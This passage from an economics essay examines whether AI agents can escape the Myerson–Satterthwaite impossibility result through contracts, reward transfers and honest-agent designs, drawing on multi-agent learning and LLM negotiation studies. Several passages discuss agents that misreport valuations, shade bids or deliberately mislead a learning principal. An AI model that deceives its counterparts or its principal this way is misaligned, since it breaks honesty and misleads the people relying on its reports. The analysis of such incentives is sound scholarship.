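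That holds only if a homeowner's own figure never affects the price. If everyone must be willing to sell, the common price must be at least the highest figure. Suppose two homeowners would accept 0.2 and 0.6, so each receives 0.6. If the second enters 0.7 instead, both receive 0.7, as long as the developer is willing to pay 1.4 in total. A price fixed in advance would remove the incentive to overstate, but the deal would then fail whenever any homeowner needed more, which becomes more likely as the club grows.

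An agent may not be honest even when honesty is its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two language models in auctions where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one of 30, though its bids were usually close. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so these errors did not reduce efficiency.

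Krier also suggests charging homeowners a recurring fee based on the price they name, and making those who block a project compensate others for the loss. These charges might well discourage owners from exaggerating their price, but they also make refusing a deal costly, and owners who would lose from such a scheme have no reason to accept it voluntarily. Krier does leave the initial allocation of rights to law and democratic politics.

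### How much the remaining rents matter

Proponents can reply that information rents may be the smaller problem in practice. In Larsen's used-car market, the unavoidable loss was at most $59 per negotiation, while traders lost hundreds of dollars more through the way they bargained. An agent that bargained better could recover some of that additional loss.

Some evidence suggests that better mediators help parties reach a deal. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analyzed tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that employees of a third-party company mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They helped the parties agree faster, rather than pressing those who disagreed to keep negotiating. AI agents could perhaps make this skill available for every negotiation.

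Agents can also relax some of the theorem's assumptions, which seems to me the proponents' best argument. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make new market designs feasible by making it easier to learn preferences, enforce contracts and verify identities. An agent that can search thousands of sellers increases competition, which reduces the rents. Easier contracting would let people agree on rules before they know their valuations, and secure disclosure can help when evidence of a valuation exists.

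The argument is most convincing for ordinary purchases, where buyers and sellers can turn to someone else. It is weaker for the street in Krier's example if the truck needs the consent of every household. The truck's agent could contact all the households in a second, but each household's agent would still gain by overstating the harm.

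## Reward transfers among artificial agents

Programs that learn from reward can make side payments by passing some of their reward to one another. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use such transfers to stop selfish agents from harming the group. An early theorem in this field states that voluntary transfers always lead to an efficient outcome. It doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because it assumes that the agent proposing the transfers knows exactly what every other agent would get by refusing.

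### Contracts that any agent can veto

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a contract before play begins. The contract specifies a transfer of reward for each situation and combination of actions, plus a transfer on signing. All transfers sum to zero. If every agent accepts, the contract applies automatically for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play without it.

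Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A contract can change this by making any defector pay the other agent 1.5. The payments cancel if both defect, and both agents end up with −1.5 if only one does. Cooperating then yields −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector, so both cooperate. Both sign the contract because they expect −1 with it and −2 without it. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

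The theorem extends this to any game in which the agents observe everything relevant. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats.

Suppose agent j would get Vⱼ if it refused and Vⱼ* under the efficient plan. The proposer writes a contract with a penalty so large that nobody departs from the plan. On signing, agent j pays the proposer Vⱼ* − Vⱼ, or receives the difference if this is negative. Agent j is left with Vⱼ, and the proposer keeps the rest of the total. The proposer can't get more, because agent j would refuse anything below Vⱼ, and an inefficient plan would leave the proposer less.

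In equilibrium, an indifferent agent never refuses. If it did, the proposer could get it to accept by offering slightly more than Vⱼ. But the proposer could always make this extra amount smaller, so it would have no best offer.

The proposer receives the whole gain, which matters little in a robot fleet with one owner but a great deal when the agents have different owners. The theorem also requires a single proposer. If several agents can propose contracts at different times, one may act inefficiently early on so that it would get more by refusing a later contract.

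### Cleanup and Harvest

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested whether agents can learn to use contracts. In the game Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract could give an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removed, taken equally from the other agents. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so eating from a sparse patch leaves fewer apples for everyone later. A contract could take up to 10 reward from an agent for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

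In Cleanup, agents that trained separately and agents that could only give each other gifts did poorly. Standard training with contracts worked well for two agents but less well for four or eight, probably because the agents settled on contracts before learning how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two phases. Agents first played under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each was worth, then learned which to propose and accept.

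With this method, groups of two, four and eight agents did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them, and often much better. The one exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly interfered with each other. A controller that learned perfectly would always do at least as well as the agents, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem. The researchers also designed the form of each contract by hand, leaving the agents to choose only one number.

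Language models can write such contracts themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without any help, and 80% when they could propose payment contracts and vote on them.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two models have to cross a board using colored chips. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone, but the other needs a chip from that player. The stronger player loses 5 points by giving up the chip, while the weaker player scores about 70 points with it and nothing without it. The models did poorly on these unequal boards, though they did better with enforceable contracts than with ordinary trading. One type of contract let the weaker player promise up to 20 of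 its final points in return for help.

Even when players know the payoffs, as in these experiments, the procedure for arranging side payments matters. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses an earlier finding by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments can backfire when each player can commit to them without the others' agreement. Suppose two drivers approach each other. If only the first swerves, they get 1 and 2, and if only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If neither swerves, both get −10, and if both swerve, both get 0. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. Swerving is then so expensive for the first driver that it will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The total falls from 3 to 2, although the first driver never pays anything.

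Geffner and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting players to small commitments over several rounds and requiring everyone's consent to continue. In one of their games, both players get 0 in the original equilibrium, while another outcome gives them 10 and −3. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to transfer 1 more unit if they reach that outcome, which brings the payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, the negotiation ends and both return to the original equilibrium.

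### A private cleaning cost

The signing payment in the contracts theorem is Vⱼ* − Vⱼ, so the proposer must know both amounts. Suppose cleaning the river reduces one agent's reward by c, perhaps because it uses battery power, and only this agent knows c. The proposer values the clean river at v, and c and v are both uniform on [0,1], as in the slot example.

If the proposer knew c, it would offer exactly c whenever c was below v, and all worthwhile cleaning would take place. Without knowing c, it faces the same problem as a buyer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It offers v/2, which loses a quarter of the gains.

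More elaborate contracts, such as a menu of different amounts of cleaning at different payments, don't help the proposer. A cleaner with cost c has a virtual value of 2c, so the proposer wants the river cleaned only if c is below v/2, which a single offer already achieves. The penalty no longer works either, because the efficient plan is now to clean if c is below v, and nobody else can tell whether an idle cleaner is breaking this plan or following it.

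If the other agent's value v is public and only the cleaner's cost c is private, letting the cleaner propose the contract solves the problem. The cleaner asks for a payment of v whenever c is below v, and the other agent agrees. If v is private too, the cleaner's offer also loses a quarter of the gains, and no voluntary contract achieves more than 84% of them without a subsidy.

The Cleanup experiments could not show this loss, because each agent's reward function stayed the same throughout training, so a proposer could learn from many refusals what each agent required. If the cleaning cost changed every round and only the cleaner saw it, the proposer could learn only how likely each cost was.

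### Gifts and outside principals

Agents can also transfer reward without contracts, through gifting. An agent can give away some of its reward at any time, but it can't commit to doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might promise a reward of 1.5 in return for cooperation, but it has no reason to pay once the other agent has cooperated. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

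*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. With one follower and no private information, the leader can easily calculate the necessary payment, which is the follower's payoff from its best alternative minus its payoff from the action the leader wants. If the follower's preferences are private, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve large cases quickly. Private information can therefore make a good contract hard to compute as well as costly to offer.

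In other schemes, an outside principal sets and funds the payments. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) trained a principal to pay two agents who collect colored coins. Each agent earns five times as much from coins of its own color, so they do best as a group by leaving each other's coins alone. The principal learned when to pay, aiming to maximize the agents' welfare at the lowest cost. A simpler scheme modeled on Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts achieved significantly lower welfare with the same subsidy.

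An outside subsidy removes the budget constraint, but the rent in these contracts arises because the principal sees only outcomes, not actions, and can't fine the agent. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%. The principal must pay the agent at least 1 on success to make effort worthwhile. At that payment, the agent expects a net gain of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, even though the principal knows the cost of effort. If success is worth R to the principal, effort is efficient when R exceeds 1, but a profit-maximizing principal pays for it only when R exceeds 1.125.

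### Contracts for hidden types

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) combines these contracts with private information about the agents. The principal offers every agent the same share of what that agent produces. The agents differ in productivity, which the principal doesn't ask them to reveal. For a given set of actions, the share divides the total without changing it, but the share also determines which agents accept. Suppose working costs 0.2 and the principal offers half of the output. An agent that could produce 0.3 would receive only 0.15, so it refuses, although its work would create a surplus of 0.1.

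A principal trained only to maximize profit accepts such losses. Tłuczek and colleagues trained principals to value equality as well, and found that these could make the agents' incomes more equal without reducing overall performance. This does not avoid the limits set by the theorems on private information, because the principal voluntarily gives up profit it could have made.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) studies a principal that learns from results. Each contract sets a threshold that determines which types make an effort, and the principal looks for the best one. As with learned prices, the principal measures its success against the best single contract, which may be inefficient. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025), the principal designs two contracts so that each of two types chooses the one meant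 for it. But this principal also maximizes its own profit, so the result is not guaranteed to be efficient.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) gives a more positive result. A principal first learns which transfers change an agent's behavior, then uses them to guide that behavior. Over time, average welfare approaches the best possible level, even though the principal doesn't initially know the agent's rewards.

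The result assumes that the agent responds reasonably well to the transfers it is offered. An agent might gain by often refusing good offers so that it seems to require larger transfers, but this would violate the assumption. Helou also cites work by Wu and colleagues on agents that deliberately mislead a learning principal. The optimistic result therefore applies better to simple learning programs than to agents that plan ahead for their owners.

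### Which theorems apply to which agents

A company that owns a fleet of robots can order them to take part, so it can use the expected-externality mechanism even if each robot pursues its own reward and alone knows its costs. If the payments are only scores, they don't have to balance, so the company could instead use VCG, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. The company can also make the robots contribute to shared benefits, which large groups rarely fund voluntarily.

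An owner can go further and give every robot the same goal, which removes any reason to lie. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that limits on communication create information asymmetries even among agents with a common goal. It predicts that strategic reasons for withholding information will become the more important problem as agents become more capable.

If a designer can read the agents' reward functions, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem may no longer apply. The designer can calculate what each agent would get by refusing and write an efficient contract. But a reward function alone may not be enough. If a robot's reward falls with the energy it uses, and only the robot can sense how worn its motor is, its current cost is still private even though the designer knows the formula. A deployed language-model agent may have no explicit reward function to read. Its prompt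 may include its owner's price limit, but the owner could have written a false one.

During training, reward is only a number, so a designer can add as much as it likes, and no one has to fund the subsidy of 1/6 for the slot. In the simplest Groves scheme, with every h term set to zero, each agent receives its own reward plus everyone else's. The designer can therefore apply it by training every agent on the group's total reward, and doesn't need reports because it can see the rewards directly.

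None of the impossibility theorems is an obstacle here, but learning may be difficult because an agent can't easily tell how much its own actions contributed to the total reward. Ivanov and colleagues also object that such methods assume control over every agent's training and ignore the cost of changing rewards. After deployment, an agent may keep cooperating, but an owner who loses money as a result has a reason to retrain or replace it.

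When artificial agents trade real money for separate owners, all the assumptions of the impossibility theorem can hold. Each owner knows its own valuation, can refuse a deal, and has no claim on an outside subsidy. Wyse and colleagues point out that an agent that can spend from its owner's bank account should not accept a loss just because the other side gains more. When the assumptions hold, two agents with independent valuations can achieve at most the second-best gains, which can be as low as half of the first-best gains.

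As with the network upgrade, contracts that any agent can veto work especially badly in larger groups. If one of eight agents offers to clean the river for 0.3 from each of the others, and their valuations are uniformly distributed, all seven accept only 8% of the time.

A platform can sometimes cover the shortfall. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that platforms that already charge for model use could adjust their fees or offer subsidies. In open-source or decentralized systems, often nobody can enforce payments.

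Sometimes a promised subsidy costs nothing. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' negotiations. The first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both choose language, the reverse if both choose the structured format, and each gets −2 if their choices differ. The platform promises 8 to whichever owner chooses language when the other doesn't. Language is then the better choice for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never pays. This works because the platform knows in advance which outcome it wants. For the processor slot, the efficient outcome depends on the private valuations, so the platform doesn't know which outcome to reward.

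### Agents that are not Bayesian

The impossibility theorem assumes that agents know the prior and correctly predict each other's strategies. Real programs may do neither, but a learning program doesn't need a prior to discover that lying is profitable. In the split-the-difference game, a buyer that tries different reports against an honest seller will find that it earns more by understating its value than by reporting it honestly.

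Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, proved that the theorem also covers many agents with mistaken expectations. The result assumes that the designer wants full implementation, meaning that each pair of valuations leads to the same decision and payments whichever of the allowed ways of reasoning the agents use. The main condition is that, for each possible valuation, at least one of these ways of reasoning leads to an outcome in which an agent with that valuation would not gain by imitating an agent with a different valuation.

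The proof assumes the designer succeeds, which means all these ways of reasoning lead to the same outcome. An agent with no reason to imitate another type under one of them therefore has no reason to do so under any of them. This is true for every type, so the outcome is Bayesian incentive compatible, and the original impossibility theorem applies.

The condition holds for models in which agents reason only a few steps ahead, as long as some agents might reason at least two steps ahead. It doesn't hold if every agent is certain to reason only one step ahead. In the slot example, a first-level buyer with a valuation of 0.5 never trades. It would gain by imitating a buyer with a valuation of 0.75, but it doesn't notice this because its expectations about the seller are wrong.

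A designer who can't be sure how agents reason can't rely on agents' mistakes in reasoning. For example, when the seller's cost is c = 0.2 and the buyer's value is v = 0.6, two first-level agents fail to trade because the seller asks for 0.47 and the buyer bids 0.4. A second-level buyer bids 0.51 and trades with the same seller.

Rubbini also describes a more important exception. Voluntary trade can be efficient, meaning that every worthwhile trade happens, if the designer accepts payments that depend on how the agents reason. Kneeland showed this in 2022 for agents who reason a few steps ahead. The agents can expect different payments from one another, and each can find honesty worthwhile given what it expects. These expectations can't all be right, so the method seems unsuitable for agents that trade often and learn from the results.

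### Agents built to be honest

If both agents report honestly even when lying would benefit them, splitting the difference is fully efficient and needs no subsidy. Developers might therefore try to build honest agents. But as Madmon and Tennenholtz emphasize, owners choose which agents to deploy, and this choice is itself a game.

For the processor slot, suppose each owner can deploy either an honest agent or one that shades its report optimally against an honest opponent. The table gives the expected gains before anyone knows the valuations, with the buyer's gain first.

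| | Seller's agent is honest | Seller's agent shades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is honest | 0.083, 0.083 | 0.037, 0.111 |
| Buyer's agent shades | 0.111, 0.037 | 0.042, 0.042 |

The owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better with a shading agent, whichever kind the other deploys, but both would be better off if both agents were honest than if both shaded. Tewolde and colleagues observed similar pressure in a simulation in which users gradually switched to better-performing models. Without contracts or other mechanisms to support cooperation, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared.

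The owners can solve this dilemma with a contract if they sign it before learning their valuations. If anyone who deploys a shading agent must pay the other owner at least 0.03, both prefer honest agents. A platform could instead admit only honest agents. Either way, someone has to check which agents the owners deploy.

Even an honest agent may not be enough, because it can pass on a false valuation from its owner, as secure hardware can. An honest agent makes a real difference only if it works out the valuation itself, for instance from the owner's job queue, and the owner can't easily manipulate the data it uses.
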